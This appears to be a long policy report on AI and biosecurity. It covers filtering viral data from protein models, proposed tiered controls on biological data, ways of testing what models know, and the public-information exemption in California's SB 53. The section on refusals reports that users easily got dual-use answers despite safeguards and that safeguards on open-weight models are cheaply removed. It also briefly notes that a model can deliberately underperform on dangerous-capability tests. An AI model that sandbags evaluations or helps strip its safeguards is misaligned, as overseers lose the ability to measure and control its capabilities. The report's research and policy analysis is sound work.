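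The drop grew with model size because the filtered models improved much less on viral proteins as they got larger. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071. On other proteins, they improved almost equally, by 0.232 and 0.231. Filtering also barely changed how well the models predicted hidden amino acids in non-viral proteins.

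The drop in correlation varied widely between viruses. It was 0.342 on the six sets of measurements from retroviruses, and those sets account for a little over half of the total decline across all 31 viral sets. Retroviruses were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that the filter had lowered the correlation at all. The correlation fell by 0.018 on nine sets from the influenza family.

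The difference may be partly because the unfiltered models had learned little about most viruses. In the related test of predicting hidden amino acids, filtering reduced performance more on the viral families that the unfiltered models handled best. ESM-2 is also worse at viruses than several other protein models. On one subset of the viral measurements, the reported results imply a correlation of about 0.26 for the unfiltered model and 0.14 for the filtered one, so even the unfiltered model predicted them poorly. The same filter might remove more from a model that was good at viruses, but the study can't show that.

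The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins. This restored average performance to the level of the unfiltered models at every size, using less than half a per cent as much data as the original training. The most expensive recovery, at 3 billion parameters, cost $47 to $79 in computing. At the same price per calculation, recovery would have cost about $15 at 650 million parameters and about a dollar at 150 million. The cost rises with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest it could become a real obstacle for much larger models, but it would have to be far higher to stop a well-funded group.

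These figures don't include the effort of finding the missing data, which is small because most of the data is public and labelled. Developers can use the labels, which hazardous text lacks, to filter out viral proteins precisely, but anyone else can use them to find those proteins.

The researchers trained each model only once and for fewer steps than ESM-2's original developers did, so a repeat might give somewhat different numbers. They measured how well models predict the properties of viral proteins, and no one has worked out how a change in those scores would affect anyone's ability to cause harm. The durability result is firmer because it held at every size they tried. They concluded that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that governments or developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

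### Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield and colleagues have the most detailed plan for controlling the data. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4. The levels are named after the biosafety levels that laboratories use to decide what precautions an experiment needs, but the two scales are otherwise unrelated. They published a shorter version of the plan in *Science* in February 2026.

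The levels depend on what a model could learn from the data, so two datasets about the same virus could be at different levels if one contained only its genome and the other included measurements of how mutations changed its behaviour. The American select-agent rules instead apply to listed pathogens and toxins.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | Open to everyone, with optional monitoring |
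| 1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of who used the data |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Verified identity, with stronger monitoring |
| 3 | How easily viruses that infect humans spread, how severe they are, and how they evade immunity or treatment | Approval of each use, in a secure environment |
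| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms | Screening in advance, in a secure environment with the strictest monitoring |

The paper calls the categories preliminary and leaves a future body of experts to specify which viral families and quantities of data belong in each. Its table of access rules gives each level only a short label, such as "use approval". The levels above 0 cover only viruses, so data on bacteria and toxins, which were both part of past weapons programmes, would stay at level 0 unless someone extended the scheme.

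For levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a *trusted research environment*, which keeps the data on a secure computer so that they can't download and copy it. Approved users send their programs to that computer, and staff check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY in England already gives researchers this kind of access to health records. Bloomfield and colleagues would add checks for dangerous biological results to the usual checks for private information. They would also stop researchers from taking away the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data, because the weights could contain what the model learned from that data.

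Medical research offers only a partial precedent for controlling access to biological data. The National Academies describes the NIH's All of Us programme, which holds health and genetic data from American volunteers. By December 2024, 1,038 institutions had signed agreements taking responsibility for their researchers' conduct. Users take a course, pass an exam and publish a description of each project. They can build a model inside the programme's system but can't take it out, so the National Academies thinks the programme may be a poor example for the data that AI developers need. Training a large model would also require far more computing power than most such systems have.

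### Acting before publication

The proposal covers only newly created data. Scientists would classify a dataset before collecting it, preferably with a simple official tool, and a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. In the bird-flu dispute of 2011, by contrast, the government's advisers considered what to withhold only after the scientists had finished the experiments and written them up.

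A dataset has to be controlled before it goes online, because nobody can recall it afterwards. A developer may leave the data out of a model's training, but if the model is open-weight, someone else can train it on that data later, as the ESM-2 experiment showed. Pannu told Axios that legitimate researchers should have the data, but objected to "posting it anonymously on the internet where no one can track who downloads it".

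Producing the data also takes a laboratory, money and skill, while computing power and programming ability are now widely available. Rules for the laboratories that make the measurements would therefore cover far fewer places than rules for everyone who might train a model. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that such rules could even help open-weight developers, who would have less reason to withhold a model if outsiders could not easily get the data that would make it dangerous.

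Each developer currently decides for itself what data to exclude. Pannu said that developers who exclude viral data are guessing, because they have no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky. A shared standard would at least let them exclude the same data, whether or not a government also restricted it.

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write and update the rules. The board would include experts in biology, AI, security, law and ethics. Many earlier American rules on risky research applied only to scientists with government grants, and often left decisions to local committees with vague instructions. The proposed rules would apply to everyone and be specific enough that two laboratories would classify the same data the same way.

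### Sharing data in an outbreak

Scientists most need to share data quickly when a new disease appears. *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, a review of the debate, cites the World Health Organization's view that sharing pathogen genomes is crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak.

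A University of Virginia academic applied this exemption to the COVID-19 pandemic in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Scientists shared the first genome of the virus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how it enters human cells, and vaccine developers were using the results before the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic in March. Many of those studies could have been classed at level 3 or 4, and the genome might have been at level 1. A panel would have had to decide whether to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how far the virus would spread, and the decision might have been needed before the panel had ever met.

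The post praises the proposal and calls for an exemption that takes effect quickly, without waiting for officials to deliberate. An automatic rule could do that, for instance by suspending the restrictions whenever a health agency reports a new human virus and letting a panel restore them later. Data released in the meantime would stay public, so the most openly available data would be on viruses already known to spread. The proposal evidently accepts this drawback, which seems hard to avoid without slowing the response to a real epidemic to reduce the risk of a hypothetical attack.

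### Whether models need the restricted data

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme assumes a model needs data closely related to a capability to acquire it. If a model could work out how a mutation changes a virus's behaviour from unrestricted sequences alone, restricting the measurements would achieve little. The researchers note that several existing models predict how well viruses will thrive using only sequences, and say they would have to revise the levels if models generalised well enough.

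The National Academies was more sceptical in a 2025 report. It argued that scientists cannot identify in advance which data points would teach a model something risky, because it is hard to tell which training data led to a given prediction. The report considers the main alternative, excluding large amounts of data, impractical and more likely to hinder research. In the report's example, a model may learn from much the same data to predict both that a virus will become more virulent and that a virus used to deliver a vaccine is harmless.

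The ESM-2 results address part of this objection. Maiwald and colleagues removed every viral protein from the training data, a crude exclusion by the National Academies' standard, and the model did not get noticeably worse on other proteins. When they removed only some viral families, the 650-million-parameter models mostly got worse at those families and not at the rest. This suggests that a model needs data from a viral family to predict its sequences well. Two of the researchers, Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook, also helped write the proposal for data levels, so a replication by a group with no stake in the proposal would be useful.

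Other findings support the sceptics. Wei and colleagues found that relearned knowledge extended more broadly in sequence prediction. Maiwald and colleagues found that a filtered model recovered part of its ability to predict viral mutations after training only on measurements of non-viral proteins, which no one proposes to restrict. This training closed 63 per cent of the model's original gap with the unfiltered model. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed well ahead, so the missing viral data still mattered.

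Filtering biological data, like filtering hazardous text, hinders legitimate research. A model that is worse at predicting dangerous mutations will probably also be worse at predicting which variants a vaccine must cover. The proposal would let vaccine researchers use the restricted data under supervision.

### Data that is already public

Restrictions on new data don't cover the sequences and measurements already in open databases. People have copied many of these collections, so withdrawing them now would achieve little. Bloomfield and colleagues don't propose doing so.

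How much their scheme could achieve therefore depends on how much new data will add to models' abilities. New plain sequences may add fairly little, since the public databases already cover so many viruses. The scheme could achieve more with functional data, which is scarcer and which laboratories are only beginning to produce in large quantities. A model's abilities might depend heavily on measurements that no one has made yet, and a government could still decide who gets to use them.

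The evidence for this proposal is mostly indirect. The developers of ESM3-open and Evo 2, as well as Maiwald and colleagues, removed sequences or structures, but a direct test would require training models with and without functional data of the kind in levels 3 and 4 and comparing them. Bloomfield and colleagues call for systematic experiments on particular datasets and describe their levels as hypotheses until then. Such experiments could produce a dangerous model, so researchers would probably need to use harmless viruses or proteins as stand-ins.

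### Who would get access

A small university could not easily afford to build a secure research environment with enough computing power to train models. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform, with user fees covering some of the running costs. This might help some laboratories, since many lack the computing power to train biological models at all. But even modest fees could exclude a laboratory in a poor country, and an American platform might not admit its staff.

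Approval could also be slow. The NIH already uses committees to decide who may see some human genetic data. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, those committees can take months, scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions, and applicants have little chance to appeal. According to the National Academies, researchers also resented a committee made up entirely of federal employees. The proposal would give applicants a fixed deadline and an appeal to a neutral body, which are sensible protections but would help only people who meet the criteria.

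If another country openly published the measurements that the United States restricts, the restrictions would mostly burden Americans. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the scheme can last only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. In *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, a podcast for the legal publication Lawfare, Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) discussed the argument that the United States should go first because it generates most of the data in the higher levels. If it does, American rules could have a large effect for a while even without a treaty.

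### Adoption so far

The general idea has broader support than these particular levels. Axios reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues say only that the researchers, at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, endorsed controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI.

By late 2026 there was no clear public sign that a government or major research funder had adopted the levels, though an agency might have done so unnoticed. Congress would have to pass a law to create the full scheme. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the NIH could write a first version in the meantime and make it a condition of its grants, as it did with earlier rules on laboratory safety. That version would not cover private companies that take no government money.

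American policy has mostly favoured pooling more data. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* calls biological data especially important for unlocking AI's potential, and the National Academies wants federal agencies to build more public datasets for training models. The Genesis Mission has a similar aim. But data can be pooled without being open to everyone. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026), a memo from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, proposes linking federal biological databases and replacing each agency's separate agreements with one tiered set of access rules. A government that built such a system could add security levels to it at fairly low cost, but adding them after opening the combined data to everyone would be much harder.

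Other groups want to control the models. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), recommends stricter checks on users for riskier tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), another post from the University of Virginia, explains that the framework has four risk levels and that a developer can reduce the risk by running a model on its own servers instead of releasing the weights. NTI planned to define the risk levels more clearly and build a demonstration platform.

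That post, written by someone who sits on academic promotion committees, expresses doubt that university scientists will cooperate. It took years to persuade such committees to give credit for open software, and most would not yet see a restricted release as an achievement. A laboratory that kept its model on its own servers would also have to pay to maintain them for years. The same incentives apply to datasets, so a scientist who followed the data levels voluntarily could lose credit to a competitor who published everything.

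## Testing what a model knows

Judging a filter, an access rule or a claim that an answer was public requires some way to find out what a model knows. Researchers can search the training corpus, question the model, or compare what people achieve with and without its help. These methods can give conflicting results. For example, a model that outscores specialists on a written test may make little difference to a beginner in a laboratory.

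### Searching the corpus

A full-text index lists the words in a corpus and the documents that contain each one. A researcher could check whether the corpus includes the collector's page about the loom by searching for an unusual phrase from it.

Altemir Mariñas and colleagues indexed 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens in the training data of Apertus, the open Swiss model. That is about twice as many as the largest earlier index of this type covers. Their index ignores capitals and accents and can allow for extra words in the middle of a phrase, whereas the earlier one finds only exact wording. Building and searching the new index took less than 0.1 per cent of the computing used to train Apertus, so the computing needed shouldn't stop other developers from doing the same.

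The researchers searched for 17 chemical terms taken from a source on chemical weapons and found at least one of them in about 3 million English documents. The list included some common industrial chemicals, and the researchers concluded that most mentions of those had nothing to do with making weapons. They also counted more than a billion English documents with terms from a dictionary of slurs and hostile language, yet Apertus does well on tests of toxic output, so word counts are evidently a poor guide to how a model behaves.

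The rare terms were more informative. Some that the researchers linked unequivocally to chemical weapons appeared in substantial numbers in languages other than English, so a developer that filters only English text would miss them.

A search of the index can also miss what a researcher is looking for. An English search would not find the collector's page, which is in German. A search for a single document would not show that three harmless ones together explain how to cut the gear. More than two-fifths of the Apertus training data is not in the index, so an empty result would not prove that a document was missing from the training data.

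Tracing tools start from a model's answer. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI offers for its Olmo models, highlights passages in an answer that match the training data word for word. A match shows where the wording occurs, but the model may have learned the fact from other documents. If the model rephrases a fact, there may be no match.

Before large indexes existed, some researchers examined samples, such as a million random web pages. This works for common material but can easily miss rare material. If 40 of a corpus's 400 million documents explained the loom's fault, a random sample of a million would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including any of them. Finding none would therefore be very weak evidence that the corpus contained none.

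A corpus index could also help someone with bad intentions. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues describe theirs as effectively an offline search engine for the open web, and anyone with access could use it to find hazardous pages. A developer might therefore let outside researchers submit searches without releasing the whole index.

### What the law makes developers disclose

Outsiders can't index a corpus that a company keeps private. Two laws require developers to publish some information about their training data, but neither requires them to publish the data itself.

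Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. In the summary, they must name the large public datasets they used, describe any licensed data, user data and synthetic text, and list the web domains that supplied the most text. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires a high-level summary of the datasets, including their sources or owners, approximate size and collection dates, and whether the developer bought or licensed them.

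Neither law requires developers to disclose how much CBRN material their training data contains. A summary might name a scientific publisher's website without listing which of its articles the developer used, and a small site with one hazardous page would probably not appear in the list of domains. Under the European template, developers also describe how they removed illegal content, but most dual-use science is legal. California's law exempts systems built for national security that only federal agencies can use, so it would not cover a model the Pentagon trained on secret information for its own use.

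More detailed public disclosure could be dangerous, for the same reason that O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents their filter removed. An auditor could inspect the corpus confidentially and publish only general findings, but neither law provides for that.

### Questions that stand in for dangerous ones

Outsiders usually can't see a model's training data, so most testing starts with the finished model. Publishing the answers to an exam on weapons would be hazardous, so researchers use proxy benchmarks such as WMDP, which the filtering experiments also used.

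The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, from 2024, has questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the biology questions cover six topics, including virology, bioterrorism and the modified viruses that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

A tester who didn't want to reveal how to repair the loom could similarly ask about gears and other textile machines. Someone who failed that exam probably couldn't repair the loom, but someone who passed might still not know about the worn tooth. A low score on a proxy benchmark is therefore better evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. A low score still doesn't prove that a model is safe, because the model could have learned the one dangerous fact without learning the rest of the subject.

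WMDP also has a design flaw that lets a model score 46 per cent on the biology questions by always choosing the longest of the four options, well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Exam writers tend to qualify the correct answer carefully, which makes it longer. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it reached 50 per cent on the public benchmark, 4 points above what choosing the longest option would score. The model may have relied mainly on real knowledge, but the score alone isn't enough to establish that. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues left out of their own multiple-choice test any questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

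Public benchmarks can also leak into training data. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the computer-based study that compared novices with and without models, a few participants found questions from two other public benchmarks posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data early on one of those benchmarks. A model trained on a crawl that includes such pages might score well by remembering the answers. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but then outsiders can't check their quality.

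### A test that experts could not look up

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and its collaborators wrote the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well a model can give practical help with laboratory problems. They chose questions whose answers would be hard to find with a web search.

The format also makes guessing difficult. In the version used for the novice study, each question had 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counted as correct only if it identified all the true ones, so picking the longest statement would not help much. A random guess among the 2ⁿ possible combinations of *n* statements has one chance in 16 of being correct with 4 statements and one in 1,024 with 10.

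For comparison, the researchers gave specialists questions they had not seen. The specialists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. That was in early 2025, and developers have since released several generations of more capable models.

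Because the experts could search the web, the comparison is useful evidence about public availability. If a virologist with a browser can't answer a question in half an hour, the information is hard to find in practice, even if it is in a forum post or a thesis. However, a person planning an attack might search for weeks.

METR also points out that the result left open the important question of whether a novice could use a model to do laboratory work otherwise beyond them. Virologists wrote the test questions in the language of virology, but a beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details to mention, just as the mill's owner might describe "stripes" and leave out that they are evenly spaced.

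### Refusal and ignorance

A model may refuse a question it could answer. In one part of the novice study, the researchers also tested models working alone and scored refusals as zero. This is reasonable for measuring how much help a user would get, but it can understate a model's knowledge.

Refusals also don't reliably keep information from users. Nearly 90 per cent of participants in the study reported little difficulty getting dual-use information from the models despite their safeguards. Steph Guerra told RAND that her team had found it "pretty trivial and low-cost" to remove the safeguards from open-weight models. Evaluators who want to know what a model has learned therefore try to test a version without refusal training or with its classifiers switched off. Outside researchers usually need the company's cooperation to do this with a private model.

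Some safeguards are harder to recognise because they scramble the model's internal processing of a subject, so it answers poorly instead of refusing. An evaluator can check for this by briefly training the model on harmless, unrelated text. If its scores on the dangerous subject recover, the model must already have had the knowledge, because the new text could not have supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues saw this recovery in models with suppressed knowledge but not in models trained on filtered text. Researchers have also shown that a model can deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while performing normally elsewhere, which is another reason to be cautious about a low score.

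Fluency can be mistaken for knowledge. Guerra, a molecular biologist, recalled watching models answer questions about biological attacks creatively, usefully and "with a lot of confidence". She could judge the answers, but most people could not. A multiple-choice test avoids this problem because it has an answer key, whereas a specialist has to grade long written answers.

### The internet as a baseline

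Uplift trials usually report a ratio:

uplift = success rate with a model and the internet / success rate with the internet alone

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. The internet-only group is a practical test of the claim that the information is public. If the information is public and easy to use, that group should do about as well as the group with the model.

Journalists and companies often make this comparison by guessing, whereas a trial would measure it. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, mentions a New York Times report that members of the armed group Boko Haram had asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, and had then used them in an attack. Pearl comments that a reputable book on off-road riding would probably have helped too. He may well be right, but the attackers might not have found, bought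 and read one.

In an early trial that RAND published in January 2024, small teams planned a hypothetical biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a chatbot. Experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The chatbots were models from 2023, and their refusals hindered the teams, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

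The computer-based study, published in February 2026, found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks where a comparison was possible. But the models working alone often did better than the novices using them. The novices evidently failed to get the models' best answers, or rejected good ones.

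The study was small. Ten people without a scientific background did the written tasks, each alternating between having a model and having only the internet, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks. Everyone knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried. In one set of tasks, the researchers gave the novices the key scientific paper, which probably made the models' advantage look smaller because those with only the internet did not have to find it.

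### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an advantage carries over to physical work. They describe their trial as the largest and longest of its kind. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten participants or fewer.

Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a well-equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had already taken a four-hour course on using language models.

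The five tasks resembled stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but involved a harmless virus that scientists use to deliver genes. Participants received goals without instructions and chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Only 4 of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Models could therefore have cut the success rate by about three-quarters, more than doubled it, or had any effect in between.

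The trial was imprecise because so few participants succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with models and 18.8 per cent without. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 per cent. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and individual ability. They estimated that AI models would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability that the true figure is above 1. They did this analysis after seeing the main result, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. The results suggest that a very large effect on such tasks is unlikely,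 at least with those AI models and users.

Other results point to a modest benefit. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the model group than in the internet group for 21 of them. In the model group, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard, but it was significant among people who had attended nearly every session.

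Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether the cells look healthy, which people usually learn from a mentor. More than half of the internet group learned it from public sources, without any human help. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model, presumably because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe.

The models were least useful for assembling DNA. Their users first requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. About 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. People who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the model group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that the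 models would have helped them.

The trial did not cover the whole route to a weapon. Participants did not have to find a laboratory, buy equipment or combine the tasks into a continuous process, and they used models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Newer evidence about written plans comes from Anthropic's own tests of its Mythos Preview model. Biologists with doctorates wrote significantly better plans with the model than with the internet alone, although none of the plans was judged fully workable.

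The internet-only condition was also artificial. Participants could read forums but could not post questions or email anyone for advice, as a real beginner might. The researchers also blocked the AI summaries that search engines now show above their results, which made the comparison cleaner, but few people still use the web that way. As models become part of ordinary search, this condition increasingly reflects what people could do a few years ago.

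Even a precise measurement of uplift would not establish the risk of an attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimate is a judgement, but it reflects how much else an attacker would need.

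### Nuclear tests behind closed doors

Knowledge of nuclear weapons is much harder to test than knowledge of biological weapons. A biologist can substitute a harmless virus for a dangerous one and publish the results, but the correct answers to questions about nuclear weapons may be Restricted Data, which only people with security clearances can check.

Anthropic arranged for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, to examine its models starting in 2024. In August 2025, the company announced that it and the agency had also developed a classifier to separate harmful nuclear conversations from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors.

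Only the agency's specialists can compare an answer with the classified record, but secrecy rules stop them from publishing the questions, the answers or their reasons for a grade. Outsiders must rely on a short public statement, usually from the company whose model was tested. The company and the agency could safely publish more about the method, including which model the specialists tested, whether its safeguards were on, how many hours they spent and whether they compared using the model with searching the open literature.

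A model's answer can be correct without adding anything new. In his framework for all four CBRN fields, Stewart asks whether a model has a distinct role or is "simply repackaging information that could be found online". He also lists abilities that a quiz about facts would not test, including writing code to simulate a process and designing a part. Engineers rely heavily on simulation in nuclear work, and a program that a model writes for a user may not exist anywhere online, even if the physics it uses is in standard textbooks.

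### Was the answer public?

A review can judge whether a model's answers are accurate without establishing how much of the information was already public. According to Pearl's account of the Wall Street Journal's July 2026 report on ChatGPT, the Journal's sources said that biology and terrorism experts had examined users' conversations about poisons and biological weapons and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons. The Decoder adds that OpenAI had rated GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education, then lowered the rating that autumn.

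If the sources are right, the experts established that some answers were correct. Neither account mentions anyone checking whether the same information was online, or comparing the users with people who had only a search engine.

The other methods also give only partial evidence:

| Method | What it can show about public availability | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Searching an open corpus | A document containing the information was in the training data, and often where it came from | Whether the document is still online, and whether the answer came from it |
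| Disclosure summaries | The general kinds of source that the developer used | The source of any particular answer |
| Proxy benchmarks | Nothing directly, since they test only whether the model knows the answer | Where the model learned it |
| Tests that resist web search | Experts did not find the answer in the time they had | Whether a longer search would have succeeded |
| Uplift trials | How well people did with public sources alone | Whether any particular fact was public |
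| Review by cleared specialists | Whether an answer matches information that the government keeps secret | Everything, for a reader without a clearance |

A company that calls an answer public could test the claim more directly. It could give one group of people the user's question and a second group the model's answer, and ask both to find the information without a model. If both groups found it quickly, the information would be public and easy to find. If only the second group did, it would be online but hard to find for anyone who didn't already know what to look for. Google's biologists, who judged the answers in the New York Times investigation to be public, presumably had those answers in front of them when they checked, like the second group.

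## Public availability as a test in law and company policy

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, makes some of an AI company's legal duties depend on whether a chatbot's answer was already public. It covers frontier developers, which are companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. New York and Illinois have adopted the same exemption for public information in laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union and the largest developers treat public availability differently.

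### What the state laws exempt

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, and most of its duties concern "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a CBRN weapon.

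The definition excludes the risk from "information that a frontier model outputs" if that information is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form". The other source cannot be a "foundation model", the legal term for a general-purpose AI model.

This exemption narrows several duties. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, which include harm from a catastrophic risk. If a model helped an attacker kill 60 people but provided only exempt information, the developer would not have to report the deaths as harm from a catastrophic risk.

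The exemption has limited effect because SB 53 doesn't ban any answer. The exemption also leaves duties under other laws in place, so a developer could not use it as a defence under the Atomic Energy Act or export controls.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same exemption, word for word. The law firm Latham & Watkins found that the new Illinois act has the same exemptions as the other two. Lawyers' summaries often shorten the wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the exempt information as "already publicly available", and Davis Polk's summary of the New York act omits the requirement that the information be available in a substantially similar form. A company that relied on either summary might assume it could ignore any answer whose facts were online somewhere.

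The California Legislature had tried different wording a year earlier in its *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, which the governor vetoed.

| Point | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to get the information | "An ordinary person" | Not stated |
| How easily | It must be "reasonably" accessible | Not stated |
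| How closely the other source must match | Not stated | "In a substantially similar form" |
| Which AI models can't count as the other source | Only very large, expensive models and their derivatives | Any foundation model |

The last change closed a loophole in SB 1047, which would have let a developer cite a smaller company's chatbot as proof that an answer was public. Under SB 53, a developer can't cite that chatbot or an open-weight model that anyone can download.

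### Two answers about a loom

The remaining words are harder to apply. Suppose a law had the same exemption for advice about looms, and the mill's owner asked a chatbot two questions.

She first asks how many teeth the worn gear should have, and the model tells her. The number is also in a museum's free online catalogue, in English, on a page that comes up when she searches for the loom's name, so this answer is exempt on any sensible reading.

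She then asks how to make a replacement. The model combines the museum catalogue with a library's engineering handbook, an old advertisement and the German collector's page. It calculates the correct diameter to replace a hobbyist's wrong one, and writes steps she can follow with the tools in her workshop. Apart from the calculated diameter, every fact is public, but no single source comes close to containing the whole answer.

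A developer that wanted the exemption would start with the phrase "publicly accessible". The handbook probably qualifies, even though reading it would require travel. SB 53 sets no limit on the time, money or skill that a search may take, and because it drops the terms "reasonably" and "ordinary person", a court might infer that the legislature no longer wanted such a limit. That inference is weak because SB 53 is a different kind of law and the legislature may have had other reasons for the change.

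The law also doesn't address differences in language. A developer could argue that a translation of the collector's page is substantially similar to the original because it has the same content. But the two are very different for the mill's owner, who doesn't read German and can understand only one of them.

The word "form" matters most for the assembled instructions. Courts usually try to give every word in a statute some effect, and the legislature would not have needed to mention form if it had cared only about whether the facts were public. The exemption also refers to "a source", while SB 1047 referred to "sources", which might mean that one source must contain the substance of the whole answer. But both states have a general rule that the singular in a statute includes the plural, so a developer could reply that four partial sources are enough. Judge Warren's opinion in the Progressive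 case supports the stricter reading, but he was applying a different law.

The developer's case is weakest on the calculated diameter. If the only published figure is wrong, the correct one is not publicly accessible, even if an engineer could easily have worked it out. Correcting a single number in a set of instructions may determine whether the gear fits.

Suppose the first gear fails, she uploads a photograph of it, and the model replies that she let the cutter drift. Many websites explain what a drifting cutter does, but none has discussed her gear. The reply is better read as assistance, which SB 53 names separately and which the exemption for "information" does not clearly cover, though a developer might call it public information applied to a new case. Courts must also interpret the law liberally in favour of its purposes, which is a reason to keep the exemption narrow.

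The exemption also does not specify whether the other source must have existed before the model gave its answer, or whether a web page written by a model counts. For example, if the mill's owner posted the model's instructions on a weaving forum, they would then be available from a website. A court would probably not let a developer rely on a copy of its own model's output, but it would have to read that limit into the law.

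### Who decides, and who must prove it

In practice, the developer is the first to decide whether a dangerous-looking answer is exempt, and it does so in private when it assesses a model before release. It can leave out of the assessment any answer it considers exempt. It may also remove details from its published reports to protect public safety, and readers then can't check whether the answer was exempt. The developer must describe and justify what it has removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

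Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53's disclosure rules, and the law does not settle who would have to prove whether information was public. Because the exemption for public information is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, a developer could argue that the state must disprove it. The state would then have to prove that no similar source exists anywhere. A court might instead apply the common rule that whoever relies on an exception has to prove it, which would be more practical because the developer only has to produce one source. The legislature did assign the burden of proof in SB 53's whistleblower provisions. Once an employee shows that their report contributed to a punishment, the employer must show that it would have acted the same way without the report.

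The whistleblower rules also contain the exemption for public information. If an employee reports a danger from a model's answers, the company may respond that the information was already public. The law protects employees who had reasonable cause to believe the danger was real, so an honest mistake about what was online should not remove that protection.

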